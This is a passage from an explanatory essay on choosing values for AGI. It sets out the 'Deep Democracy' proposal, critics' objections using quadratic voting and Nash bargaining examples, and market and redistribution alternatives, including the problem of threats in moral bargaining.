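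Shared rankings are still useful for preventing the worst outcomes. Korinek and Balwit, for example, think almost everyone wants to avoid human extinction. Rights can protect such agreements while leaving people free to disagree about everything else. Smaller groups usually agree about more, so a company or a city could give its AI fuller instructions than the whole world could.

Existing laws and customs apply by default, so a person who may not kill someone may not program a robot to do it either. But operators sometimes break the rules, and new capabilities can cause harm that no rule covers. Korinek and Balwit would fill these gaps using social norms, laws, markets and the design of the technology. They also suggest impact assessments like those governments require before an airport is built. A market remedy could be a tax equal to the harm a system causes. Goldstein and Salib expect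 such a tax to become easier to set as AI gets better at measuring these harms.

### The argument over deep democracy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (August 2025), John wants AGI to follow a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", which is far more than a shared minimum standard. A 51 per cent majority would no longer get everything, and an unusual value would keep some place in the future if even a few people cared about it enough.

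John's case rests partly on hedging against moral error. If a few things turn out to be astronomically more valuable than everything else, a future shaped by everyone's values has a good chance of including some of them. Suppose ten groups hold different moral views, and only one group would use the world's resources to create something worth a million units. Giving each group a tenth of the resources secures 100,000 units. Letting one group chosen at random control everything gives a 10 per cent chance of the full million, which is also worth 100,000 on average. The argument therefore appeals most to people who dislike risk, or who expect a struggle for total control to destroy a lot of value.

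A critic replied that the proposal was underspecified. Nobody could object to a process that responds deeply to everyone's values, but any actual procedure has to make trade-offs. Two candidate procedures show that the objection is serious.

Quadratic voting, which John mentions, helps intense minorities. If ten people in a hundred each put all 100 of their credits into one decision, they get 10 votes each, or 100 in total, and beat ninety opponents who spend one credit each. But five equally determined people would get 50 votes and lose to 95. If the decision left no room for compromise, the outcome would take no account of the five people's values, however strongly they held them.

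The discussion of the post also considered Nash bargaining. Among the options that leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without an agreement, this method chooses the one with the highest product of people's gains. It needs no common scale, because doubling one person's numbers doubles every product. However, the result depends heavily on what happens if there is no agreement. Suppose each step away from a townsperson's favourite amount is an equal loss. For the same hundred people with the same preferences, the method chooses 2.4 if the town would spend nothing on parks without a deal, and 8.9 if it would spend 10.

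The critic also questioned whether anyone will ever choose values for "the" AGI. Companies sell many versions of their models, which mostly follow customers' instructions, and customers would avoid a model that kept putting humanity's preferences first. This describes everyday use well, but companies also set limits that apply to all their customers, and the public could help choose those limits.

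The critic's main alternative was trade, which already directs resources towards what people want in great detail. Goldstein and Salib add that much of what people want is hard to put into words until they see real products and prices, so markets can draw out preferences that a survey of people's values would miss. Buyers also don't need a majority, as Friedman argued, so a few people who care deeply about a forest can buy it from owners who hardly care.

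But trade gives people influence in proportion to their wealth, and high fixed costs can leave small groups without the products they want. The critic acknowledged the first problem and suggested redistributing wealth, possibly on a large scale. Goldstein and Salib likewise rely on taxes and transfers. In their view, even a perfect AI planner could not improve on a well-functioning market with the right starting distribution of wealth. People would still have to choose that distribution through politics, and so would again have to decide how much weight each person deserves.

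Bargains over moral questions are also vulnerable to threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think a minority that cares about doing good could trade for very valuable outcomes, but that threats could wipe out the gains. For example, someone could threaten to harm animals unless people who care about them pay. An AI that responded to every intense preference could face the same extortion, so John's proposal needs a defence against it as much as the market does.

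Trade and redistribution also reach only those who can own things. Animals and future people can't spend money, so someone would have to hold it and spend it for them. Under deep democracy, today's voters could use their influence to protect these groups, but only as far as the voters already care about them.
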